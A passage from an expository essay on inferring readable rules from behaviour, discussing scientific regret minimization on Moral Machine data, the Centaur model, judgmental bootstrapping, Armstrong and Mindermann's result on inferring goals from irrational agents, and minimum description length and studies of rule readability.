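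A small tree can also perform much worse than the full model on ordinary tables of data, as it did in the income survey that Liu and colleagues analyzed.

Two rules with nearly equal accuracy can also disagree about many particular cases. If each is wrong about 6% of decisions, they can disagree on as many as 12%. The errors may also be concentrated on a few people. Rule C's two-point deficit against Model A, for example, comes entirely from the last half hour of the day. If one request in twenty arrives then, Rule C's error rate on those requests is 40 points higher than Model A's. The two look nearly equivalent in the overall figures, but Rule C is poor at predicting what the librarian will do for a borrower who comes in at 5:45.

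## Should the rule reproduce the noise and mistakes in the behavior?

Rule C and Model A both get some of the librarian's decisions wrong, but these errors may not all have the same cause. On some days the librarian may misread a date or feel generous, and she would decide the same request differently a week later. This variation is noise, and it has no pattern for a rule to capture. Her refusals near closing time follow a pattern, so if they are mistakes, they are systematic errors, which recur under the same conditions.

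No rule can predict noise, and a rule fitted to it will do worse on new decisions. An observer should therefore leave noise out whatever the rule is for, though noise is hard to recognize. The observer should include systematic errors if the rule is meant to predict behavior, but not if it is meant to state the norm that someone is trying to follow.

### Using a better predictor to filter out noise

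The usual way to improve a readable model is to look for what its worst errors have in common. With a lot of data this can mislead, because the largest errors are often due to chance. Suppose 100 people answer each of 10,000 questions, and the true share of yes answers is 80% every time. By chance alone, the recorded share will be off by about 15 percentage points on a few questions. An analyst who starts with the largest discrepancies will end up looking for a pattern in these chance errors.

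*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) proposes comparing the readable model with a neural network's predictions instead of the raw data. A network trained on enough decisions draws on many similar cases, so its prediction for one case can be closer to the truth than the recorded answers for that case. The method is called scientific regret minimization because the analyst should regret only the errors that a better model could have avoided.

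Let f(x) be people's true tendency in case x, and let the recorded behavior be y = f(x) + ε, where ε is random noise with variance σ². Let g(x) be the readable model's prediction. Averaged over cases (written E), the squared gap between the data and the readable model is

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ².

The analyst wants to know f − g, the real error of the readable model, but sees it mixed with noise that no improvement to g can remove. Now let f̂ be the network's prediction. The gap between the network and the readable model is

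E[(f̂ − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + 2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E[(f̂ − f)²].

The noise has gone, but the network's own errors, f̂ − f, have taken its place. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the network is the better guide when its errors add less than the noise did:

2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E[(f̂ − f)²] < σ².

The network's squared error shrinks with more data, so a large enough dataset should satisfy the condition. The middle term depends on whether the two models err together, and it can make the condition too easy to meet. If the network made exactly the same errors as the readable model, f̂ would equal g and the left side would be −E[(f − g)²], which is never above σ². The analyst would then learn nothing from comparing the models, because the comparison would show no differences.

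Nobody can check the inequality directly because f is unknown. Agrawal and colleagues instead trusted the network once it predicted people's decisions better than the readable model did. That test also rules out the case where both models miss exactly the same patterns.

In the library example, Model A could serve as the network. The observer would flag the refusals at closing time, which Model A predicts and Rule C does not, and disregard decisions that neither can predict. The method treats all these disregarded decisions alike, although some may be noise and others may depend on facts missing from the record, such as how politely the borrower asked.

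### Fifteen million decisions about a driverless car

Agrawal and colleagues tried the method on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a driverless car should kill when it cannot save everyone. Of roughly forty million decisions, they used the 15,226,477 in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians, either by staying in its lane or by swerving. The groups contained up to twenty types of character, including a girl, a male executive, a criminal and a dog. Some were crossing legally, some illegally and some with no signal to obey.

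Their readable model gives each side a value,

v = Σ uᵢnᵢ + Σ λₘaₘ,

where nᵢ is the number of characters of type i, uᵢ is the worth of one such character, aₘ is 1 if moral principle m applies to that side and 0 if not, and λₘ is the weight of the principle. The model began with two principles, a penalty for a side that the car can save only by swerving and a penalty for crossing illegally. The probability that someone saves the left side is e^v(left) / (e^v(left) + e^v(right)).

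The neural network had more than 3,000 parameters, and the readable model had 22. The readable model predicted better on small samples. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), an earlier version of the study, found that the network predicted better only with more than 100,000 decisions.

The largest gap between the readable model and the data came from a dilemma that 649 people had answered. A car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and could swerve into a dog and three cats. According to the data, 99.4% let it kill the people, while the readable model had predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that this result was noise and that the readable model was right not to reproduce it, because in each of the 44 similar dilemmas they found, only 11.3% to 25.5% of participants had killed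 the people. An analyst who trusted the result would have looked for a principle that puts pets before people.

They were surely right to set it aside, but the kind of noise in their equations can't explain it. If 17% of people would really let the car kill the humans, chance would rarely move the result among 649 people by more than three or four points. A recording fault, or someone submitting the same answer repeatedly, is more likely. Other results are also suspicious, including a dilemma on which 1,124 people were almost unanimous although both models predicted a fairly even split. A network can help identify bad records like these, but only where it has similar cases to learn from. In an unusual dilemma, a surprising choice that people really made would look the same as a fault.

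The second-largest gap was less extreme. An old woman and a pregnant woman were crossing illegally, and a dog and a cat were crossing legally. Of 924 participants, 5.1% chose to kill the women, while the readable model predicted 59.1% and the network 25.8%. The readable model was wrong, but by less than the 5.1% figure suggests, because the share ranged from 14.7% to 35.8% in twelve similar dilemmas.

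The largest gaps between the two models' predictions were more useful. In many of these cases, the car was heading for a person who was crossing illegally, and could swerve into an animal that was crossing legally. In one example from the earlier version, 77.9% of participants saved a pregnant woman over a cat. The network predicted 79.7% and the readable model only 41.1%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally outweighed the difference between a woman and a cat. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a principle that people come before animals, regardless of the crossing signal. Another cluster of errors led them to add a principle that favors the young over the old.

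Both principles matched contrasts that the designers of the Moral Machine had built into the dilemmas, so Agrawal and colleagues added the other four: more lives over fewer, fit over fat, female over male, and high status over low. In later rounds they added special treatment for groups such as doctors and pregnant women, and then combinations of the principles with the signal and the car's path. They stopped when the readable model predicted as well as the network.

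| Model | Weights or parameters | Correct predictions on dilemmas held back from fitting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Characters and two principles | 22 | 75.6% |
| With the six contrasts added | 28 | 76.0% |
| Final readable model | 211 | 76.8% |
| Neural network | More than 3,000 | 76.8% |
| Automatic selection from all two- and three-way combinations | 181 | 75.8% |

The last row shows a standard statistical method that starts with every combination of two or three features and discards those that don't matter. It kept 181 features and still did slightly worse than the model with 28, which supports the claim that looking at the right errors finds principles better than searching blindly.

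Agrawal and colleagues call the final model entirely interpretable, and a reader can look up every weight. But the weights are misleading when read one at a time. A dog has a higher weight (0.333) than an old man (0.271), yet the model predicts that people would rather save the man, because a separate weight of 1.034 puts humans before animals. The version with 28 weights is much shorter and only 0.8 points less accurate.

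Even a table of the most common answer to each dilemma is right only 80.4% of the time on the data used to build it. Most of the remaining errors reflect disagreement among participants. The equations treat this disagreement as noise, but someone who always saves the animals is not behaving randomly. A rule for a crowd can therefore leave out a principle that a minority follows consistently, and a neural network that predicts the crowd will not recover it.

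Searching through errors will also turn up accidental patterns. To guard against this, Agrawal and colleagues preregistered three experiments with 2,086 new participants, writing down their predictions and planned analyses before collecting the data.

Agrawal and colleagues predicted that people favor humans over animals less strongly when the human is a criminal. When the car was heading for a person who was crossing legally, 88% saved a homeless man over a dog, but only 65% saved a criminal. All 18 such comparisons went the same way. They also predicted that people more readily excuse children for crossing illegally when no adult is with them. Three of the four differences they expected were statistically significant, as was one of the eight comparisons in which they expected no difference.

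The remaining prediction concerned dilemmas with no crossing signal. If the car was heading for the person whom participants valued less, they treated that person almost like someone crossing illegally. For example, with no signal, 14% saved a man in the car's path over a woman, well below the 25% midpoint between the results for legal and illegal crossing. All eight results in this experiment matched the predictions.

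### Letting a language model revise the rule

Scientific regret minimization needs a very large dataset to train the network and a patient analyst to find patterns in the errors. A model called Centaur offered a way to avoid collecting the data. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it by training Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments containing more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialized cognitive models did in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them.

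Binz and colleagues then used Centaur to study an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts approved of each. The experts differed in reliability, and participants knew how reliable each one was. The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. One of its suggestions was that people pick the product with more approvals and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert.

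To score this rule they used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rises with poor fit and with extra parameters, so lower is better. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5. The researchers looked at the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was greatest. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer approvals because a more reliable expert had approved of it. So they replaced the strict order of the two steps with a weighted average:

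value = σ(a₁ + a₂/2 + a₃/4 + a₄/8) + (1 − σ)(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄).

Here aᵢ is 1 if expert i approves, experts are numbered from most to least reliable, and σ is a number between 0 and 1 that differs from person to person. If only the best expert approves of one product and only the two worst approve of the other, the first product has a value of 1 and the second 2 − 1.625σ. Anyone with σ above about 0.62 therefore leans toward the first, while the strict rule always picks the second. The new model scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur. The model is still readable, but it requires a separate σ for each person, whereas the old rule was a sentence that anyone could apply by counting.

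Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, gave the analyst's job to a language model as well, Qwen3-32B. Their program fits a readable model to each participant and finds the choices that Centaur predicts clearly better than that model does. It sends these choices and the model's code to Qwen3-32B, which writes a revised version. The program repeats this five times.

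The researchers started from three standard strategies and ran the process ten times from each. The final models had an average AIC of 80.72, with a standard deviation of 17.05, and the best scored 71.73. One of the best gave extra weight to the most reliable expert, much as the human analysts' model did.

This shows that the process can work without an analyst, but the best run makes it look better than it is, because that run was the best of thirty and the same choices guided the revisions and determined the scores. AIC penalizes extra parameters but not a long search through possible programs. The automated version also removes the human step, which Agrawal and colleagues had defended as a safeguard against spurious features, such as the traces of particular hospitals that some networks have picked up from medical images.

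Centaur has drawn a lot of criticism. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call it a step toward a model of behavior without cognition. They argue that it proposes no mental mechanism and could probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, even data from an imaginary creature whose memories get clearer with time. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, got a comparable fit on one well-known learning task from other language models that had no training on the task and only looked up a description of its structure. They conclude that Centaur's fit is not evidence that it works the way people do.

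These are good reasons not to treat Centaur as an explanation, but scientific regret minimization only requires it to predict well. The explanation is supposed to come from the readable model. Evidence about when Centaur's predictions can be trusted therefore matters more here.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguish between predicting a person's next choice from the earlier ones and producing a whole series of choices unaided. In a task where the better of two options switches halfway through, a model that expects people to repeat their last choice will usually be right. Left to play by itself, it would never switch. They found that Centaur predicted choices in such a task better than the original Llama did, but adapted less well when it played alone, and in some runs it never changed its choice after the switch. (The choices to predict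 came from a standard learning model, not from people.)

This is a potential problem for regret minimization. Centaur's input includes a participant's earlier choices, so it may predict a choice from the participant's habits, and the analyst may then look for an explanation in the products. Namazova and colleagues also tried a card-sorting test that was not in Centaur's training data. A specialized model predicted people better than Centaur did on that test, so Centaur would have failed the practical test that Agrawal and colleagues applied to their network.

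The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and colleagues found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* covers research suggesting that Centaur was mostly good at memorizing patterns. If so, an analyst could mistake a quirk in how the experiments were written up for a fact about people. It would be sensible to check that Centaur predicts behavior in a new experiment better than the readable model does before using it there, and to test any new principle on fresh participants, as Agrawal and colleagues did.

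### A model of an expert can outperform the expert

Besides improving predictions, removing noise can make a rule better than the behavior it was inferred from. In judgmental bootstrapping, a researcher fits a simple formula to an expert's past judgments and then uses the formula in place of the expert. The formula reproduces the expert's judgments only roughly, yet it is often more accurate than the expert.

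In *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg compared clinical judges with linear models of their judgments. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists and trainees used the personality-test scores of 861 patients to judge whether each was psychotic or neurotic. Their judgments had an average correlation of 0.28 with the actual diagnoses. The models, which multiplied each test score by a weight and added up the results, reached 0.31, even though they were fitted only to the judges' answers. They did better because they weighted the scores the same way every time, while the judges did not.

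The lens model equation, which Ledyard Tucker put in its standard form in 1964, shows when this works. Write r for the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes. Then

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

Rₑ is how well the best linear formula predicts the outcomes, and Rₛ is how well a linear formula predicts the expert's judgments. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. C is the correlation between their errors, so it is high when the expert has useful knowledge that no linear formula captures.

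Replacing the expert with the formula gives a correlation of G·Rₑ. If the expert knows nothing beyond the formula, C is 0 and the formula is more accurate whenever the expert is at all inconsistent. For example, with G at 0.9, Rₑ at 0.7 and Rₛ at 0.8, the expert's correlation is 0.50 and the formula's is 0.63. If C is 0.3 instead, the expert's correlation rises to 0.63, the same as the formula's. In *Determinants of Linear Judgment* (2008), Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth pooled results on 249 tasks from 86 articles and found that replacing judges with their linear models helps on average, but that the benefit depends on the task.

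Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) compared judges with several kinds of formula on five data sets, including Goldberg's. The models of the judges beat the judges every time, but formulas that weighted every factor equally beat those models every time. Even random weights did about as well as the models, provided that each had the right sign. The experts contributed mainly by knowing which factors mattered and in which direction, rather than how much weight to give each. This helps legibility, because counting the points in favor is easier than applying a list of fitted weights.

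Bootstrapping leaves systematic errors in place. If all the psychologists overrated one test score, the models fitted to their judgments would also give it too much weight. A linear formula fitted to the librarian's decisions would be strict near closing, just as she is, if the time of day were one of its inputs. Without that input, her strictness near closing would make the formula slightly stricter all day. The formula would also miss rare but decisive facts, such as a stay in hospital, unless someone had thought to include them. To claim that the formula is more accurate than the librarian, the observer would need an outcome to compare both with, such as whether borrowers returned later books on time. No such outcome is available if the only aim is to do what she would want.

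### Goals and mistakes from the same behavior

Even after removing all the noise, an observer may want to separate what someone is trying to do from how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observers can't do this from behavior alone, and argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't help.

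Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward into behavior and includes every bias and weakness. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π when p(R) = π, meaning that a person with those goals and that way of pursuing them would behave exactly as observed. They assume that the observer already knows π completely.

Their Theorem 1 states that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always produces π. Since this planner produces π from every reward function, the behavior rules out none of them. The other half of the theorem is true by definition: if a planner can produce π from some reward function, that reward function is compatible with the planner and π.

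This ambiguity is worse than the one potential shaping creates, where the tied rewards at least agree on which policies are best. Here the tied rewards can be opposites. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because the combined behavior is just a longer policy, and the same proof applies to it.

Someone who wants to help such a person has no policy that is safe under every possible reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one for a given reward. Whatever policy the helper follows, its regret under some possible reward is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward.

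The librarian's decisions are compatible with all the pairs in this table. The first three are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate.

| Planner | Reward function | What refusing a first offender at 5:45 would mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the reward and always produces her actual decisions | 0 for everything | Nothing, since she has no goals |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She did exactly what she wanted |
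| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She did the worst thing she could, as always |
| Sensible in the morning, careless when tired | Goodwill and equal treatment | She made a mistake |
| Flips the sign of the reward, then plans as in the row above | Ill will and unequal treatment | She had a rare success |

Another pair that fits the behavior has a planner that is sensible all day and a reward that includes getting the till counted on time. A colleague would take this pair and the one in the fourth row seriously and dismiss the rest. It is hard to say what makes the rest worse, because all the pairs predict every decision equally well.

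### Why simplicity does not help

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. A simplicity prior gives shorter explanations a higher probability before any evidence comes in.

They argue that no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, because a program can work out the policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward. Anyone who has the policy can also build the degenerate pairs with a few more lines of code. The first, for instance, adds only an instruction to ignore the reward and a reward of 0. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

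Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest program for the librarian's policy is 10,000 bits long, and that turning it into a degenerate pair takes 50 more. The pair in which she values goodwill and gets careless when tired must also determine all her decisions, so if applying a planner to a reward takes 20 bits, this pair must be at least 9,980 bits long. It may need to be much longer, because it also specifies which of her refusals are mistakes and how bad they are. If it is 10,300 bits long, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit makes the degenerate pair 2²⁵⁰ times as likely.

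A sensible account of her goals may be the shortest way to describe her policy, as Ng and Russell suggested, but a degenerate pair can save length by using the same structure. Its planner can contain the entire account as a subroutine and run it to get her decisions, without labeling any of it a goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest. Their claim that the sensible pair is more complex is still a conjecture, but they give three plausible reasons for it. First, people's biases are full of detail, which a complete account of their mistakes has to include. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about what counts as rational, both between cultures and within them, and even change their own minds. If the same behavior can be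 judged in several ways, choosing one judgment takes information that the behavior doesn't contain. Third, thousands of years of interest in human rationality have not produced a simple method for inferring goals from behavior.

The pair with the opposite reward is a problem whether or not the conjecture is true. Take any planner and reward, reverse the sign of the reward, and have the planner reverse it back before it starts. The behavior is the same, and the description is longer by a few symbols at most. Even those symbols may favor the wrong pair, since which sign is shorter to write may depend on whether the programming language was built to maximize rewards or minimize costs. So even if sensible pairs were very simple, a simplicity prior would hardly distinguish a librarian who values goodwill from one who values ill will and is bad at getting it.

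### How much depends on the premises?

The length of a program depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their claim is false in some languages, since a language could use the single symbol 0 for the correct account of a person's goals and need enormous programs for every other account. They limit the claim to languages, including ordinary programming languages, in which short programs can do a few basic operations, such as flipping a sign or finding the best action in a list. A language designed to make sensible accounts short would avoid the problem, but its designer would already have to know which accounts are sensible.

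Other measures of complexity don't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann consider adding a penalty for a program's running time, but a planner that ignores the reward is as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner doesn't help, because each degenerate pair has at least one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex rules out the degenerate pairs in the table, but one can get around this by splitting the cases in two and using a different degenerate pair for each half.

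The assumption that the observer knows the whole policy mostly makes the result stronger, because real observers know less. It also means that the librarian's words are part of her behavior. If she tells a colleague that she should have let the borrower off, every pair in the table predicts that remark too. In the third row, she says it because it is the worst thing she could say. To treat her regret as evidence of a mistake, the observer has to assume that she is sincere and knows her own mind. Hart's distinction between rules and habits also needs this assumption, because it relies on how people criticize themselves and others.

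But a policy leaves out how a person arrives at a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that his hand is better. Her action is the same either way. An observer who could see the steps inside her head could tell which goal she has, but only if they knew which steps stood for the cards and which for Bob's manner.

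### Replies and the assumptions they need

Paul Christiano made a related argument in *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard* (2015). He asked how to find even a rough description of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and unlimited data on what the person would do in any situation. If a model has one part for goals and another for errors, he argued, adjusting both to improve its predictions does not make the part labeled "goals" any more correct. The most accurate model of a chess player, for example, predicts the player's blunders, so a machine that copies the model plays as well as the player but no better. To play better, the machine would need a way to tell which moves were blunders, and that would not improve its score for predicting moves. Similarly, Centaur can predict choices in an experiment without showing which of them people would take back.

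One reply is to learn people's biases from data instead of guessing them. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how simulated agents with known biases, such as shortsightedness, plan. The theorem means that this can't work without further assumptions, and they tried two. In one version, the observer knew the agent's true reward in some of the tasks and could learn from those how the agent planned. In the other, the observer started by assuming that the agent was close to rational, then adjusted that assumption to fit the data.

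Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network only approximated the planner, and the resulting errors far outweighed the benefit. Shah and colleagues suggested combining data with existing knowledge of human biases. In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues had already inferred preferences together with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. This method works better the more closely a person's biases match the ones it includes.

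Armstrong and Mindermann still consider it possible to infer goals. People do it all the time and often agree with one another, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake, and observation can't establish them. They propose looking for the smallest set of these assumptions that would be enough to infer goals.

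Several assumptions could settle the librarian's case, though they can give different answers. If people's goals don't change with the time of day, her refusals at 5:45 are mistakes. If people usually do what they want in everyday matters, the refusals are part of her rule. If her calm judgment the next morning should count for more than what she did when she was tired, the observer should ask her then. Each assumption is easy to read and dispute, so an observer who infers a rule from her record can write the assumption next to the rule for the librarian and her colleagues to challenge.

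The library could also run an experiment using a task with a known reward. It could give her a written policy for made-up requests and ask her to apply it in the morning and just before closing. She would know the goal, so any difference would have to come from how she works when tired or rushed. This assumes that she is trying to follow the instructions and that fatigue affects made-up requests as it does real ones. If she applies the policy perfectly at 5:45, fatigue becomes a poor explanation of her real refusals, and the case for including the time of day in her rule gets stronger.

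## Is the shortest description also the most readable?

Researchers often look for the shortest rule that fits the behavior. Information theory supports the claim that a short rule is less likely to have fitted noise. Many researchers also expect short rules to be easier to read, but this has to be tested with readers, and the evidence is mixed.

### Counting the bits in a rule and its corrections

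Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. The measure applies to any record of decisions. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea separately in the 1960s. A million decisions that alternate between "waive" and "charge" have a very low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them all. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because very few sequences of that length have a much shorter description.

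No program can calculate every record's complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. If one could, a program much shorter than a million bits could use it to go through all possible records in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. This is a contradiction, because a record with that complexity can't be printed by a program that short.

Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't separate a rule from its exceptions. The shortest program for the librarian's record has to reproduce her slips as well as her usual practice, and it may mix the two together. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is more practical. In its two-part form, the observer agrees on a code for writing rules, compares some candidates and chooses the one with the lowest total

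L(rule) + L(record | rule).

The first term is the number of bits needed to write the rule, and the second is the number needed to correct its mistakes. Anyone with the rule and the corrections can reconstruct the record exactly.

Suppose that Rule B takes 40 bits to write, Rule C takes 120 and Model A takes 4,000. Every decision is either a waiver or a charge, so the corrections only have to identify the decisions that the rule gets wrong. If it gets a share e of them wrong, the average cost per decision is the binary entropy

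h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

This is 1 bit for a rule that is wrong half the time, which is no better than writing out every decision, and 0 for a rule that is never wrong. It is 0.469 for Rule B, 0.327 for Rule C and 0.242 for Model A. Multiplying by the number of decisions and adding the length of the rule gives these totals in bits:

| Decisions in the record | Rule B (10% wrong) | Rule C (6% wrong) | Model A (4% wrong) |
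| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 87 | 153 | 4,024 |
| 1,000 | 509 | 447 | 4,242 |
| 100,000 | 46,940 | 32,864 | 28,229 |

Rule B has the lowest total up to about 565 decisions, and then Rule C does. Model A takes 3,880 more bits to write than Rule C but uses 0.085 fewer bits per decision, so its total falls below Rule C's after roughly 45,600 decisions. At 20 requests a day, six days a week, the library would need more than seven years to collect that many.

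Describing a rule takes a fixed number of bits, while its mistakes add bits with every new decision. As data accumulates, the rule's length matters less, and eventually the model with the best fit gives the shortest total description. But a reader's limits don't change with more data, so the substitute at the desk would find Model A's hundreds of weights just as hard to use after 100,000 decisions as after 100.

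The figure of 45,600 holds only for these three candidates. If a fourth exception for the last half hour captured Model A's whole advantage and took 30 bits to state, the extended rule would total 392 bits at 1,000 decisions, and Model A would never become the shorter description. So when a large model starts to give the shorter description, it is worth looking for a pattern that nobody has put into words yet.

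Real behavior can contain many small patterns, though. Suppose another exception takes 30 bits to describe and corrects one of Rule C's mistakes per thousand decisions. Including it shortens the total description once the data covers more than about 7,500 decisions. With enough data, MDL would justify hundreds of exceptions like this one, each easy to read but together far too many to remember.

### Why a short rule can be hard to read

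Armstrong and Mindermann's point that length depends on the language matters most for short rules. For any two programming languages, the Kolmogorov complexity of a record differs by at most a fixed constant, because a program in one language can include a translator for the other. A translator of a few thousand bits hardly matters for a record of ten million decisions, but with rules of 40 and 120 bits, the choice of language can easily change which one is shorter.

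In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) had to choose how to encode weights when they used MDL to select small neural networks. They wrote each weight as a fraction, which makes 0.1 short (1/10) and 0.02234 long (1117/50,000). In ordinary binary notation, 0.1 has infinitely many digits. They chose fractions to match their intuition about which numbers are simple, so the code fits that intuition only because they designed it that way.

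They tested MDL on six artificial languages, such as strings of correctly nested brackets. In the main experiment, networks selected with MDL came closer to the best possible predictions on test strings than networks selected with the usual penalties on large weights. For nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), the search shortened their hand-built network from 967 bits to 431 and kept its predictions almost perfect. But the result is still a network of weighted connections, and we can't tell from its bit count whether a person could work out what it does.

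Short descriptions can also leave the reader with a lot of work. In Perl golf, programmers compete to write the shortest Perl program for a task, and Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, call the results famously incomprehensible. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* borrows an example from the cartoonist Randall Munroe, who imagined driving directions to take every left turn except onto highways with prime numbers or streets named after presidents. This might be the shortest description of a route, but a driver would have to check whether each highway's number is prime. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't include this work because it measures the length of a program, not the number of steps needed to run it.

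Compression also removes the redundancy that helps readers notice errors. If a written policy reads "waive the fee for a first offense, so a borrower with no earlier offenses pays nothing", a misprint in one half will contradict the other. In a perfectly compressed code, almost every string of bits is a valid description, so one wrong bit would turn the policy into a different one, and nothing in the text would reveal the mistake.

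Names are another way to shorten a description. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Nine letters become three items, but only for someone who already knows the agencies.

### What happens when a computer invents the names

Library learning applies MDL to names. A computer looks for pieces that recur in many programs, defines each piece once and replaces the copies with a short reference. A new definition f is worth adding if it lowers

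|f| + Σ |program rewritten with f|,

where the bars stand for length and the sum runs over all the programs.

For example, suppose six library policies all contain the condition "the borrower was in hospital or the library never sent a reminder", and each copy takes 50 bits, for a total of 300. Defining the condition once as "excused" takes 50 bits, and using that name six times at 5 bits each takes another 30, so the total falls to 80. But a substitute librarian who has never heard the term has to look it up.

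DreamCoder (Kevin Ellis and colleagues, 2021) alternates between solving tasks with its current library of definitions and compressing the solutions into a better library. Its definitions had no meaningful names, and readers had to know both the task and a mathematical notation for functions to understand them. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) added a step in which a language model writes a name and a short description for each new definition. In a set of text-editing tasks, the compression step produced "fn_42", which matches a, e, i, o or u, and the language model renamed it "vowel_regex".

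Grand and colleagues had expected the shorter programs to help Codex, the OpenAI language model they used. Without a library, Codex solved an average of 76% of the text-editing tests. With the compressed library but no names, it solved 53%. Adding names and descriptions raised this to 63%, so this documentation recovered less than half of the loss. The loss on questions about simple scenes was much smaller, and documentation recovered most of it. On drawing tasks documentation recovered none of the loss, which Grand and colleagues blame on mistakes in the descriptions. According to one description, a drawing function doubled a length that actually stayed the same.

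Grand and colleagues also ran a search that tries combinations of library functions without using language. It solved 22% of the text-editing tests in the time allowed with the basic functions alone, and 51% with the unnamed library that had hindered Codex. The compression therefore helped a solver that doesn't use names, even though it hurt Codex, which relies on them. Human programmers also rely on names, so unnamed libraries may hinder them too, but Codex is not a person and the results varied considerably between runs.

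Kovačič and colleagues had language models rewrite groups of Python programs around a shared library, then chose the candidate with the shortest description among those that passed the original tests. They measured description length by how predictable the code was to a language model, Qwen 2.5. A word or symbol to which the model gives probability p adds −log₂ p bits. Ten cryptic symbols with a probability of 1/1,024 each therefore take 100 bits, while forty conventional ones with a probability of 1/2 each take only 40, so the longer text has the shorter description. This measure comes closer to what programmers find natural, because the model learned from code that people wrote.

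*Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* first reported a test in which four judges compared pairs of rewritten programs for 19 problems without knowing the scores. Description length matched their preferences best, although counting words and symbols also did reasonably well. This was weak evidence because the judges were members of the research team. A later version of the paper reports a study with 14 participants and 129 judgments. Participants tended to prefer the programs with the shortest description length, followed by those with the fewest words and symbols, and then those with the best Maintainability Index, a traditional measure of code quality. Only the difference between description length and the Maintainability Index was statistically significant.

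This is encouraging for compression in general, but it doesn't show whether predictable code is better than code that is merely short. The studies measured which version people preferred, not whether they could predict what the code does or find its errors. Judges in the first study were told to care most about whether the new functions were reusable.

Almost 40% of the functions in the resulting libraries were used only once. Such a function makes the code longer than writing its contents in place would. It can still lower the description length by dividing a program more naturally, which Kovačič and colleagues regard as an advantage.

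### What slows readers down

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) was among the first studies to test whether people find smaller models easier. According to *On Cognitive Preferences*, people were less accurate, slower and less confident with more complex models, although the effect was weaker in parts of the study. Lage and colleagues note that people also liked decision tables best and answered more accurately with them than with the other formats, so a rule's layout matters as well as its size. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016) later found a clear relationship between the complexity of decision trees and how easily people could use them.

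Lage and colleagues measured how much different kinds of complexity hinder a reader. They recruited 900 people online for six experiments and analyzed the answers of 367. Most of those excluded had failed the practice questions. Participants read sets of rules about which foods or medicines suited various aliens, a subject new to everyone. They then predicted a recommendation, checked one, or said whether changing one fact would change it.

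The table gives the estimated effect of each change on the time people took to answer correctly. The ranges cover the food and medicine versions.

| Change to the rules | Effect on answer time |
| --- | --- |
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds slower |
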